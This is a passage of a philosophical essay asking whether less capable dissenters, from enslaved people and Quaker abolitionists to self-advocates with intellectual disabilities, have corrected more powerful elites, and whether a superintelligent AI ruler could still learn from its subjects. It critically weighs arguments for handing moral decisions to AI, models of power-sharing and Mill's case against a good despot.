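Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases to fit each other, did not help either. Many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' belief in the Bible's authority and in white superiority. People who start from such beliefs can make them consistent and still defend slavery.

Anderson therefore looks for ways to correct bias that do not depend on the biased person's own reasoning. The most important is contention, or collective pressure such as boycotts, disobedience and revolt. She argues that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their wishes. Contention also gives the powerful information. In the French Caribbean and the American South, everyday resistance by slaves made the authorities notice how badly masters were treating them. According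 to Tam, the authorities responded by granting slaves some rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and a way to complain formally about abuse.

People who have been wronged also have to make their own claims, in a form the powerful cannot dismiss. White abolitionists tended to describe slavery as cruelty and to offer pity. Wilberforce once gave a dinner for a charity that helped Africans and Asians in Britain, and seated his guests of colour behind a screen. Black abolitionists insisted that the issue was their dignity, and demanded equal political and legal rights. Brown's remark that none of the leading British campaigners really asked enslaved people what they wanted supports Anderson's argument. Their failure to ask may help explain why Parliament thought six years of unpaid apprenticeship was a reasonable kind of freedom.

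Anderson also recommends experiments in living, which can test the predictions of the powerful. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) looks at Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after emancipation, where governments tried different forms of free labour. Many white observers judged the experiment by how much sugar or cotton the plantations produced. When freed people worked shorter hours on the estates and grew their own food, these observers called them lazy. The freed people thought they were acting like any free farmer, working for themselves and spending time with their families. So Anderson argues that everyone affected must have a say in designing and interpreting an experiment, because otherwise the powerful may only confirm what they already believed.

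Furman's letter is a problem for Anderson's view of contention. He wrote it a few months after the authorities in Charleston hanged Denmark Vesey, a free Black carpenter, and 34 other men for planning a slave revolt. The threat of revolt led white South Carolinians to pass harsher laws and defend slavery more openly. Anderson can answer that they had crushed the plot and kept all their power, so they still had no need to listen. But if the powerful listen only once they can no longer enforce their wishes, it is hard to tell whether they have learned or have only been forced to give in.

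The history of the American South suggests that those in power can be defeated without learning. The Union army ended slavery there in 1865. By the early twentieth century, the white politicians who had regained power had taken the vote from most Black southerners and segregated public life by law.

### Cases that do not fit

Anderson's 2015 argument depends heavily on one case, American slavery. That case was unusual in how much wealth slavery gave its defenders and in needing a civil war to end it, so it is a poor guide to how often argument fails. Slaveholders were also the people least likely to be persuaded. The pamphlets that failed to persuade Furman may have persuaded readers in Ohio or Yorkshire who owned no slaves and who later voted, petitioned or fought.

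Tam objects that Anderson's theory does not fit British abolition either. Most of the people who petitioned, gave up sugar and ran the society were white Britons acting on behalf of slaves, so the movement was not a contest between slaves and their owners. She attributes its appeal to national pride, arguing that reasoning about what "we" do moves most people more than abstract morality does. For example, a poet in the *Derby Mercury* warned the country in 1823 that slavery was "a spot of dishonour".

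Tam's objection is strong for the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 but weaker for emancipation in 1833, because Samuel Sharpe and his followers did confront their owners directly, and Parliament began to prepare emancipation within months. The rebellion also caused some of the shame Britons felt, since they could hardly take pride in a government that hanged hundreds of people for going on strike.

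Animals and children are a different kind of exception, because they gained legal protection without mass resistance of their own. Parliament protected horses and cattle in 1822, at the urging of gentlemen. In 1833 it banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. Adult workers had campaigned hard for this, partly because mills that sent children home earlier might have to shorten the adults' day too. In 1889 Parliament passed a law against parents' cruelty to their children, mainly because of a charity's campaign.

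These laws show that people other than the victims can apply the pressure. They may still support a milder version of Anderson's view, in which, if the victims cannot protest, reformers may correct only the wrongs that powerful people can easily give up. The animal laws punished carters and drovers but spared hunting, a cruelty that lawmakers themselves enjoyed. For children the evidence is mixed, because the factory law imposed costs on mill owners, some of whom fought it.

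### What let the Quakers change from within

The Quakers of Pennsylvania are a strong counterexample to the view that those in power yield only to pressure. Many members of their Yearly Meeting held slaves in the early eighteenth century, but in 1776 the Meeting moved to expel anyone who would not free his slaves. No army, boycott or election forced it to, though some members had feared a revolt.

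Brown thinks the Quakers could change because they had no fixed creed. Members had to share certain values, such as peace and the belief that everyone has access to an inner light from God, but no official doctrine said that slavery was permissible. They also distrusted wealth and violence, and slavery depended on both. Critics could therefore present abolition as a way of being a better Quaker, and they made it a test of the sect's purity. It was much harder to make such an argument to Baptists like Furman, who thought the Bible had settled the question of slavery.

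Brown also says that Quakers made more room for dissenters than other churches did. This is true only up to a point, since their leaders kept antislavery writing out of print for decades and expelled Benjamin Lay. But they could not easily stop a local meeting from raising the question again, and Chester's Friends did so repeatedly. Each time, the Yearly Meeting had to give some reply. An organisation whose top committee chose what to discuss could have avoided the subject.

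It also helped that most members could imagine living without slaves. Figueroa and Fouka suggest that Quaker merchants in Britain may have found it easier to condemn the slave trade as they moved into industry. In Pennsylvania, which had no sugar plantations, farmers could hire labourers instead. Quakers in Barbados, where nearly everyone's income came from sugar, heard many of the same arguments but never abolished slavery, and their numbers dwindled.

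Persuasion was also slow, and it did not work on everyone. Almost everyone whom Pennsylvania's Quakers held as slaves when the Germantown protest reached them in 1688 must have died before the 1776 rule against slaveholding. The Society removed some slaveholders without changing their minds, by expelling members who still refused to free their slaves after years of visits. Its power over them was limited, because a Quaker could leave the meeting and keep his slaves.

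## Have people with less reasoning ability ever corrected those with more?

The people who first objected to slavery and to the exclusion of women were often poorer than those who overruled them, but nothing shows that they were less intelligent. Nobody tested the intelligence of Benjamin Lay, Olaudah Equiano or the cotton worker Selina Cooper, or of the men who ignored them. Their schooling is a poor measure of it, because money and law largely decided who went to school. The wealth and offices of Lay's opponents are enough to explain their power over him.

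Such cases therefore can't show that good reasoners may learn from worse ones. Disputes in which somebody had measured the gap in reasoning ability would be better evidence, and people with intellectual disabilities took part in several. An intellectual disability is a lasting difficulty with reasoning and everyday tasks that begins before adulthood, usually with an IQ below about 70. In the late 1960s, groups of people with this diagnosis began to say publicly what was wrong with how officials, doctors and parents treated them, starting a movement now known as self-advocacy.

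### What the experts believed

In the early twentieth century many doctors and lawmakers, influenced by eugenics, saw such people as a danger to society. Oliver Wendell Holmes expressed their view in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck. He reasoned that a country that could ask its best citizens to die for it could ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He added that such sacrifices were "often not felt to be such by those concerned" (DNA Learning Center, *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (3)*). According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Virginia's law applied only to inmates of state institutions.

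Holmes made a claim about what people with intellectual disabilities feel, and they could say whether it was true. Buck should not count as one of them, because her school record casts doubt on the mental age of nine that the superintendent of her institution gave her.

North Carolina continued sterilising people until 1977, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Sweden, where self-advocacy began, had a sterilisation law from 1935, as Persson Bergvall and Sjöberg's *Åratal* (2012), a Swedish history of disability, records.

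The alarm about heredity faded sooner than the institutions did. The psychologist Wolf Wolfensberger, in *A contribution to the history of Normalization*, describes the thirty years after 1930 as "momentum without rationale". Some institutions had more people on their waiting lists than in their wards. Professionals would call for fewer beds or less stench in a ward, but before about 1965 they hardly ever wrote that large institutions were a bad idea in themselves. Most published criticism came from a few exposés by outsiders. Wolfensberger campaigned for the reform that followed, so he had some reason to make the earlier period look bleak.

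Parents and professionals also shared a kinder belief, that people with intellectual disabilities could not make their own decisions and needed protection from risk. The main American parents' association called one of its early leaflets *We Speak for Them*.

### Clubs in Sweden, a convention in Oregon

Bengt Nirje, who ran the Swedish parents' association, disagreed. In 1965 he started a club in which college students spent time with people with intellectual disabilities and had to let them make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. Club members held a national meeting of twenty people in 1968 and a larger one in 1970, according to the dates Nirje gives in the interview *Bengt Nirje on Normalization* (1993). At the 1968 meeting they discussed leisure, holidays, job training and their wages in sheltered workshops, which employed disabled people apart from other workers.

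In the spring of 1969 the association taught 16 adults how to form a club, debate and chair a meeting. Their IQs ranged from 36 to 60, according to Nirje's paper of that year, quoted in the Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities' *We are people first*. Only about four people in a thousand would be expected to score below 60, so the gap between these students and their teachers was real. The man who chaired the last session said he would like to organise such courses himself if he were not retarded, because his comrades in institutional schools needed help to win respect.

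Nirje recalled that the meetings caused an uproar. Critics told him that the members couldn't think, and that it was dangerous to let them organise. But anyone who doubted that the members could run a meeting could come and watch one, so the members did not have to out-argue a psychologist about their abilities.

The idea spread to England in 1972 and to British Columbia in 1973. Several people with intellectual disabilities travelled from Oregon to the Canadian conference, where the advisers seemed to do much of the talking, and went home to plan their own. At a planning meeting, one man who was tired of the label "mentally retarded" said he wanted to be "known as a person first", and his group took the name People First. The Open University's *Two pioneers of self-advocacy* instead credits the name to Ray Loomis, another self-advocate, who founded a group in Nebraska.

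On 12 October 1974, Valerie Schaaf, then in her early twenties, opened the first People First convention before more than 500 people on the Oregon coast, according to Oregon State University Libraries. Several of the founders had lived at the Fairview Training Center, a state institution. Shapland's *From people last to People First* describes Fairview as a reform when it opened in 1908, because it took people out of asylums. Its staff separated residents by age, sex and ability, and set the men to farm work and the women to laundry. About 10,000 people had lived there before it closed in 2000.

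Institutions like Fairview admitted some people because they were poor or unwanted, so some early leaders may not have had an intellectual disability. The safer examples are people whose ability had been measured, such as the Swedish students, or whose condition is not in doubt, such as Tom Houlihan, who had Down's syndrome and sat on the board of the Nebraska group. In 1980 he toured Britain with two advisers to explain self-advocacy, according to Paul Williams's *Self-Advocacy History Before 1984*. Williams, who had organised several of the early British conferences, also describes a 1980 survey which found that about a third of the day centres in England and Wales had, or had once had, a council of attendees. Some of these councils wanted their members to be called students instead of trainees. Later groups lost the goodwill of some staff, who started to see them as troublemakers, according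 to Community Living's *Speaking up for 50 years*.

### Which objections were theirs?

The call to leave the big institutions predated Schaaf's convention. The introduction to a reprint of Nirje's *The Normalization Principle and Its Human Management Implications* (1969) traces the principle of normalization, that disabled people should live as much like everyone else as possible, to a Swedish government committee of 1943. Parents took it up, and Denmark wrote it into law in 1959. In the United States, Burton Blatt, a professor of special education, toured several institutions with a photographer who hid a camera at his belt, and published the pictures in 1966 as *Christmas in Purgatory*. Nirje visited Minnesota's state hospitals in 1967 and called some of the conditions "horrible" and "inhumane". Both men contributed to a volume for a presidential committee (Bank-Mikkelsen, Blatt and colleagues,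 1969), five years before Schaaf opened her convention.

Residents knew what institutions were like long before Blatt did, and some had run away. But professionals and parents published the case against institutions first, and the parents had already built organisations that could lobby. *Changing the Debate* (2016), a history of the Oregon movement, accepts that self-advocacy grew partly out of the parents' movement.

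Later evidence supported the critics of institutions. In 1977 a federal judge ruled that Pennsylvania had to move people out of Pennhurst, a large institution near Philadelphia, after a mother sued over her daughter's treatment. Researchers who followed the residents found that those who moved to small homes gained more everyday skills than similar people who stayed. Most families had opposed the move, but most of those whose relatives moved came to approve of it.

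Self-advocates have a better claim to have noticed the harm of labels first. Experts had used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as technical terms until they became insults, then replaced them with "mentally retarded", which the parents' associations still had in their names. Schaaf wanted to get rid of that term, and she objected to labels for people in general. She told her audience to label jars and streets, but "don't label persons". In material from the Alaska Department of Health, self-advocates suggest not mentioning a disability unless it is relevant. The American parents' association dropped "retarded" from its name in 1992, and Congress removed "mental retardation" from many federal laws in 2010.

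They also criticised arrangements that their allies ran. Parents' associations managed many sheltered workshops and had to balance their budgets, so they were poorly placed to notice that the pay was too low. Gord Kyle, writing for Community Living Ontario, describes an early Canadian People First agenda that included workshop wages and a strike at a workshop in Carleton Place. In OPB's *People First*, Linda Gheer, a former Fairview resident, remembers that People First wanted to help people live on their own and leave group homes, which many reformers saw as the answer to institutions.

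The clearest challenge to the thinking behind *Buck v. Bell* came in Canada. A mother asked the courts to approve the sterilisation of her adult daughter, known as Eve, who had an intellectual disability and great difficulty communicating. The mother, a widow nearing sixty, was not a eugenicist but feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she would have to bring up the child. A national committee of self-advocates with intellectual disabilities won permission to take part in the case. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that no court could authorise the sterilisation of someone who could not consent unless it was medically necessary, because nobody could be sure it would benefit that person.

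It is hard to know how much the committee influenced the judges, since other groups and their lawyers made arguments too. The year after the Canadian ruling, Britain's highest court allowed the sterilisation of a 17-year-old girl with an intellectual disability, and one of its judges called the Canadian conclusion unconvincing. Even so, the committee's members had a right to be heard on a question that Holmes had settled for people like them in 1927 without asking what they felt.

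Self-advocates mostly objected to things in their own lives, such as where they lived, what they earned and what people called them. Someone can report that a rule hurts him without knowing which rule would be best for everybody. But self-advocates sometimes spoke up for others, as the committee did for Eve, and those in the Alaskan material want to close every institution and help people who cannot speak to have their decisions understood. Some parents of people with severe disabilities reply that a person who can address a convention does not know what their children need. This reply has some force, but it also applies to the parents, who have never lived with such a disability either.

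Allies without intellectual disabilities also strongly influenced what the movement said. They raised the money, booked the halls and chose the topics of many early meetings. Psychologists who interviewed people with intellectual disabilities around 1980 found that many said yes to a question and then yes to its opposite, so an adviser who asked leading questions could easily hear his own opinions repeated. The best evidence that self-advocates contributed their own ideas is therefore the objections that allies had reason to resist, such as the complaints about pay and labels.

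### The Children's Petition

Young children reason less well than adults on almost any test, and they have often objected to beatings. In 1669 Parliament received *The children's petition*, a pamphlet against the "accustomed severities" of English schools. According to Socialist Standard's *Running Commentary*, a "lively boy" presented it on behalf of schoolchildren. But its author is unknown and was probably an adult. The complaint was also old, since the Roman teacher Quintilian had condemned the flogging of pupils in the first century.

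The London schoolboys who went on strike in 1889 are a better case, because one of their four demands was an end to caning. Courts usually supported the teachers. An EBSCO reference article describes a magistrate who decided that a schoolmaster's cane was too weak and gave him a stronger one. Magistrates were more sympathetic if they vividly remembered their own beatings.

Parliament voted by 231 to 230 in 1986 to end caning in state schools, mostly because of adults' efforts. A teachers' society had campaigned against the cane for years, and two Scottish mothers had won a case against Britain at the European Court of Human Rights in 1982. The boys of 1889 had been right nearly a century earlier, but they could not make Parliament act. Its members had always had access to Quintilian's argument.

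### What a gap in IQ measures

People with low test scores may still judge some things as well as or better than people who score higher. In *Preparation Of Persons With Mental Retardation For Adult Living* (1974), Rosemary Dybwad warned against treating an adult with a "mental age" of nine as a nine-year-old. The figure averaged results from many smaller tests, so the same adult might score at the level of a 12-year-old on some and below nine on others. It also left out life experience and the ability to get on with other people. A woman who had spent twenty years in an institution might know more about how staff behaved at night than the psychologist who tested her.

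That knowledge helps explain how self-advocates could correct more able people, but it also limits what their success shows about a superintelligence. An IQ score ranks a person against other people and doesn't measure how much reasoning ability they have, so nobody can compare the gap between 50 and 130 with the gap between 130 and a mind far beyond any human. The two sides were also alike in ways that made correction easier. Nirje knew what it was like to want a wage, a holiday and his own room, and every magistrate who heard a caning case had once been a child.

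## Would a far more capable ruler still have anything to learn?

A superintelligence that governed a country could probably find out what life in an institution is like without a convention like the one in Oregon. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they would make fewer moral errors than people do. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world.

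Human dissenters may have seen what elites missed because they had lived with the practice they opposed, did not profit from it, could speak without permission, or outnumbered the elite. Whether the governed could teach a superintelligence anything depends on which of these advantages they would keep.

### Which advantages would remain?

A ruler that could read every court record and talk with millions of people at once would not need the Lancashire cotton workers to bring a petition to Westminster. But if it learned about their working lives by asking them, it would still be learning from them. It could do without them only if it could work out their answers from other evidence. A Brexit voter who commented on the essay on Forethought's website doubted that such evidence exists. This reader kept hearing wrong explanations of the vote and could not see how even a superintelligence would infer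 anyone's values from that vote. But a ruler would have far more evidence than one vote.

Another reader argued that an AI with no body and no risk of dying could not grasp what is at stake in a moral decision, any more than someone who has always lived in an affluent bubble could. In *Can AI do philosophy*, Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar worry, that a mind unable to feel pleasure or pain might not see why pleasure is desirable. He replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that if moral insight requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But an AI that learns its intuitions from human writing may also learn common human mistakes. Few of the people past elites enslaved left writing that could correct those mistakes.

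A ruler with no use for sugar or money would not share the Barbados planters' motive for defending slavery, so self-interest might disappear. Bentham's Bulldog adds that evolution shaped human motives without regard to morality, while developers can build an AI with moral aims in mind.

But the developers have motives too. Suppose the Overseers of the Press, the committee that approved Quaker writings, had trained an AI in 1700 and corrected every answer that offended them. The AI would have owned no slaves, but it would have learned to advise caution about condemning slavery. Adelstein discussed a related danger with the researcher Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast. If people reject an AI's moral conclusions because those conclusions look weird, they may lock in a mediocre morality. Some readers of the essay worried more about deliberate capture, since a company or state that could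 rewrite the AI's values would control every institution the AI ran.

Independent judgment is harder for a single ruler to preserve. A monarch in 1700 could imprison a critic but could not do the critic's thinking. If one superintelligence writes the laws, advises the courts and answers everyone's questions, its mistakes may appear in all three, with nobody independent of it to notice them. The ruler could try to avoid this by setting up a council of separate AIs.

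Today's language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, suggest that such a council might think too much alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many models, 349 of them in the largest set. Pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Faulty answer keys may account for some of this agreement, because good models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

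*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) gives an example of what this does to voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models get 15 tries. But the Quaker Yearly Meeting was in much the same position in 1688, when it had the right answer from Germantown but no procedure for picking it out.

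These figures compare models with one another on questions with known answers. They do not show how often people would be right when the models agree on a mistake, which is what matters for the people being governed.

A ruler could easily imitate the advantage a population gets from its size. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a "superreflector", a power-holder who has AIs make the best case for every known human value system and invent millions of new ones, in search of insights worth adopting. The author expects this to do at least as much good as having other power-holders who really believe in the rare systems. An AI advocate could certainly argue against slavery more clearly than Benjamin Lay did.

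Producing good arguments is not enough, because somebody also has to recognise them. Richard Furman, the Baptist minister who defended slavery in 1822, knew the argument from the golden rule and thought he had an answer to it. A superreflector with a similar blind spot could generate the right value system among its millions and then discard it. The ruler can also stop running its simulated dissenters, whereas Lay kept coming back after the Quakers threw him out.

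### The case for handoff

Bentham's Bulldog starts from the same history that leads Anderson to trust protest from below. Nearly every past society discriminated, tortured people or fought needless wars, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first without grave moral errors. He suggests our errors may involve the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about, and the future treatment of digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers.

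He expects a well-built AI to avoid such errors because it would reflect much more carefully and make decisions on explicitly moral grounds, whereas human societies often drift into cruelty without asking whether it is right. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. If Bostrom is right, we may not be able to learn much from the history of ethics about how far a better mind could get.

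Before handing power to an AI, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that it has no hidden aims, and a record of good decisions in smaller jobs such as running a company. Professional philosophers could also judge whether it was better at philosophy than the best humans. Its preferences should be stable but change in response to good arguments. A ruler that met all these conditions would make few moral errors almost by definition, so a lot depends on whether anyone could tell that it met them.

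He also rejects a compromise in which AIs advise and humans decide. Giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make Carlsen play worse. Teams of a human and a computer could once beat a stronger chess computer, but they no longer can. He adds that people accept the moral advice they mind least, so consultation will leave in place the errors they are most attached to. If a superintelligence had governed Barbados in 1671 and proposed to end slavery, most of the free people there would have objected, while the enslaved would have told it that it was right, and it should have overruled the objections.

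This is a good argument against a human veto but a much weaker one against listening, because Carlsen could read an amateur's suggestions and ignore them, losing only the time it took. Chess also has an agreed way to tell who was right, since an amateur and a champion who disagree about a move can play on and see who wins. Moral disputes can lack such a test because people disagree about what counts as success, and the slaveholders of Barbados would have counted a rich harvest.

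In *Can AI do philosophy*, Bentham's Bulldog discusses a proposal for checking AI philosophy that relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AIs until some surpassed them, those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. Errors could build up along the way. If each round had a 5 percent chance of rewarding persuasive reasoning over sound reasoning, and no later round corrected the mistake, the chance of ten rounds without such an error would be only about 60 percent. In the podcast, Moorhouse also doubted that AIs grading one another would work as well as it needs to.

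Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman may be the most promising. Shulman would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. He would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and trust those systems on ethics. But an excellent forecaster could still start from the wrong moral intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that reflection may only make a mind's beliefs more consistent, and a consistent set of beliefs can include a defence of slavery.

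Shulman would also treat agreement among differently built AIs as a sign that they are right. One reader posted an AI-generated critique of the essay, which objected that AIs trained on similar data may share blind spots. The studies of correlated errors support that objection, though AIs that reason as differently as he wants might agree on fewer mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and that AIs would probably come closer than humans even if they failed. But an AI might be far ahead of people in engineering and only slightly ahead in ethics. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs is bound to lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.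 A ruler with such uneven abilities would have more resources than its subjects, as past elites did, without being much more capable on the questions that dissenters raise.

### Would ideal reasoners agree?

A mind that reasons perfectly could find every moral error by itself only if good reasoning leads to one morality. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The proposal works well only if those wishes are largely compatible.

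Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, doubt the assumption that ideal reasoners would end up agreeing, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They think people can likewise design safe AI without assuming that everyone would eventually agree.

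Leibo and colleagues observe that some human disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. People in different cultures have held that fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or respect for rank. So they borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a huge quilt than like seeing something true and deep more clearly. They would spread decisions about AI among many overlapping authorities and let communities shape the systems they use.

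The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A defender of convergence can reply that no human has ever reasoned under ideal conditions, so disagreements among ordinary people do not show what ideal reasoners would conclude. Leibo and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the axiom, and they think the question needs study.

They also have trouble explaining what Lay was right about. They say that a society can hold together through coercion, self-interest, habit or a sense that its institutions are legitimate. Barbados in the 1670s did so mainly through coercion. They treat the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes as something particular societies defend for practical reasons, and could say the same about slavery. But someone who objects to being a slave usually means that slavery is wrong, whatever his society finds workable.

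Moorhouse and William MacAskill raise a similar doubt in *Convergence and Compromise* without ruling out moral truth. They disagree with the surprising number of draft readers who thought that even a global dictator might, under good conditions, work out what is truly valuable and bring it about. People's moral views may look close today only because nobody has reflected very far. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. If there are no objective moral facts, even two people who both conclude that only happiness matters may never agree on which experiences are the happiest. Objective moral facts would make agreement more likely, but people might find the truth too alien to follow.

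What a ruler could learn from its subjects depends on whether ideal reasoners would converge. If they would, a good enough ruler could eventually reach the right principles unaided, as Peter Singer's view of ethics suggests. If they would not, the ruler's reflection would give it only its own answer, and it would have to find out separately what its subjects would conclude. Bentham's Bulldog allows for this second possibility. If there are no moral facts, he wants the AI to decide as a parliament of moral theories would, with seats in proportion to how many people would accept each theory after ideal reflection. To allot the seats, the AI would have to know how billions of people would choose to reflect and what they would conclude. It might predict this better than anyone else could, but the obvious way to check its predictions would be to ask the people themselves.

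Agreement might also leave out some of those affected. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that past victims of discrimination won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do that, though people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Developers might design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it. Human objectors could speak up for both, as Humphry Primatt did for horses, but they would have no special access to what a digital mind feels. On that question, the ruler might know more than the people it governs.

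Nobody knows whether reflection would bring agreement, so in *Better Futures* MacAskill (2025) recommends aiming first for "viatopia", a condition in which many moral points of view can flourish, many futures remain open, and people make the major decisions carefully. He also accepts that a society run by AIs might converge on the right view. Protecting dissent therefore doesn't require assuming that the dissenters will turn out to be right.

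### How many people should share power?

*The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should hold power after an explosion in AI abilities if the future is to be nearly as good as possible. The estimate is between 10,000 and a million, provided these people differ from each other about as much as randomly chosen living humans.

The simplest model has three kinds of power-holder. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the author assumes is the correct goal. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched. "Easygoers" care mostly about our own galaxy. If the power-holders auction off the universe, bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. The share of possible value achieved is *B*/(*B* + *R*), where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

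Let *p* be the chance that any power-holder is a bodhisattva, *q* the chance that one is a rival, and *N* the number of power-holders. The expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*) multiplied by the chance that at least one bodhisattva or rival is present, which is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. In the author's example, *p* and *q* are both 1 in 10,000, so the expected share is about 1 percent with 100 power-holders, 9 percent with 1,000 and 43 percent with 10,000. With 100,000, it has almost reached its ceiling of 50 percent.

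The recommended group size depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, which the author can only guess. The author guesses that 0.1 to 50 percent of people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right intuitions. Multiplying the low guesses gives one person in a million, and multiplying the high guesses gives one in four. The upper end of the recommended range comes largely from the low guesses, because a group needs about a million members before it is likely to include a one-in-a-million person.

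A second model concerns things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person cares about a shared good one-thousandth as much as about a private project. A deal in which each person gives up one unit of their private project for the shared good is then worthwhile only if at least 1,000 people take part. The author guesses that the fraction could be anywhere from one down to a millionth, so the gains again extend up to about a million people.

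However, the risk of a "destroyer", someone willing to ruin the whole universe, is a reason to have fewer power-holders. If between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, adding them to the first model implies that having more than about 10,000 power-holders does more harm than good. The author thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, calls the destroyer rate a "wild guess", and suspects that the best number of power-holders is higher than the models imply.

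Most of these gains have nothing to do with learning. A bodhisattva improves the future by buying galaxies, without having to change anyone's mind. The essay's discussion of reflection is more relevant to dissent. The author thinks a lone dictator would probably live among yes-men and that arguing with equals would help, but that most of this benefit would come from the first 10 to 100 power-holders. Advocates of rare values could add more until the group reached about 10,000 people, when it would probably include a superreflector who could do the advocates' job.

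A single superintelligent ruler has no equals, so its subjects would have to supply the arguments. The author accepts that people without power could in principle speak for rare values, but expects them to be less effective. They might lack the AI help needed to develop their ideas, they might be afraid to press a ruler whose goodwill they need, or the ruler might not take them seriously. The essay is therefore better evidence for dividing power than for the hope that a lone ruler would learn from its critics. The people who share power would also have to be diverse, and the author points out that any small group that seized power would probably consist of people with similar backgrounds.

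### Do they miss different things?

How much a ruler could learn also depends on which errors each side misses. Suppose a society's laws and customs contain 1,000 moral errors, and a superintelligent ruler finds 990 of them by itself. Its subjects are much worse judges and notice 5 percent of errors of every kind. They notice 50 errors in all, but on average only 0.5 of the ten the ruler missed.

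If the ruler misses ten errors in a thousand and its subjects notice 30 percent of those ten, they catch three errors that the ruler missed, even if they notice nothing else. Subjects who notice fifty errors spread evenly across the thousand would catch, on average, only half an error that the ruler missed, so the first group is six times as useful.

The subjects' contribution is the number of errors the ruler misses multiplied by the chance that they notice each one. Making the ruler more capable reduces the first number. If it missed only one error in a thousand, the same subjects could be expected to catch no more than 0.3 errors per thousand. But greater capability does not by itself determine the second number. In chess it has fallen close to zero, because the positions that defeat a strong computer are also too hard for people. Some moral questions may be like that, such as how much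 weight to give a kind of mind that has never existed before. But a ruler that has never been in pain may find some questions hard that are easy for anyone who has.

So the more a ruler resembles its subjects, the less they may be able to teach it. One that learned its values from human writing would tend to miss what most writers missed, and most of its subjects would miss the same things. A ruler with a stranger mind might make errors any child could point out, but it would be more dangerous to live under. In either case, the most useful critics would probably be people whose lives its training had barely covered, such as those who write little or, like Eve in the Canadian case, have great difficulty communicating.

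An objection helps only if the ruler can recognise that it is right. If the ruler recognises one in three of the correct objections to its own blind spots, it corrects only one of the three errors its subjects notice, and accepting a single mistaken objection could cancel that gain. A far more capable ruler could easily examine every objection, but it would have to judge them accurately on the subjects where its own judgment had already failed.

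## Would such a ruler listen and change course?

A ruler might see that an objection is right and still do nothing. Its subjects might also stop objecting, because nothing they say can change what happens to them. Mill was more concerned with the second danger. In *Considerations on Representative Government* he attacked a common saying of his day, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good monarch.

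### Mill's good despot

Mill argued that a despot who governed well would have to be all-seeing, with detailed knowledge of every branch of the administration in every district, although a king has only the same twenty-four hours in his day as a labourer. He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that some despot had managed it. The result, he wrote, would be a man of "superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of a "mentally passive people".

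A superintelligence could watch every district at once, which Mill thought nearly impossible for a despot. His case against good despotism therefore depends on his claim that it makes people passive. He thought that few people bother to think about matters they cannot affect. Even under a mild despot, only people with an established reputation could hope their suggestions would reach him. People would also care less about their country if they had nothing to do for it. Mill concluded that in an advanced nation a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it leaves people without the spirit to resist the next ruler.

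Unlike Mill's despot, an AI ruler could read every complaint and send a considered reply the same day, even to a mill worker with no reputation. She would probably keep writing only if she believed that a complaint could change a decision. British women who could not vote petitioned Parliament for almost fifty years, so people can keep thinking about public affairs without formal power. But those women were writing to men whom voters could remove, and some members had already voted for their cause. No people has ever lived under a ruler who answers everyone and whom nobody can remove, so Mill's prediction is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

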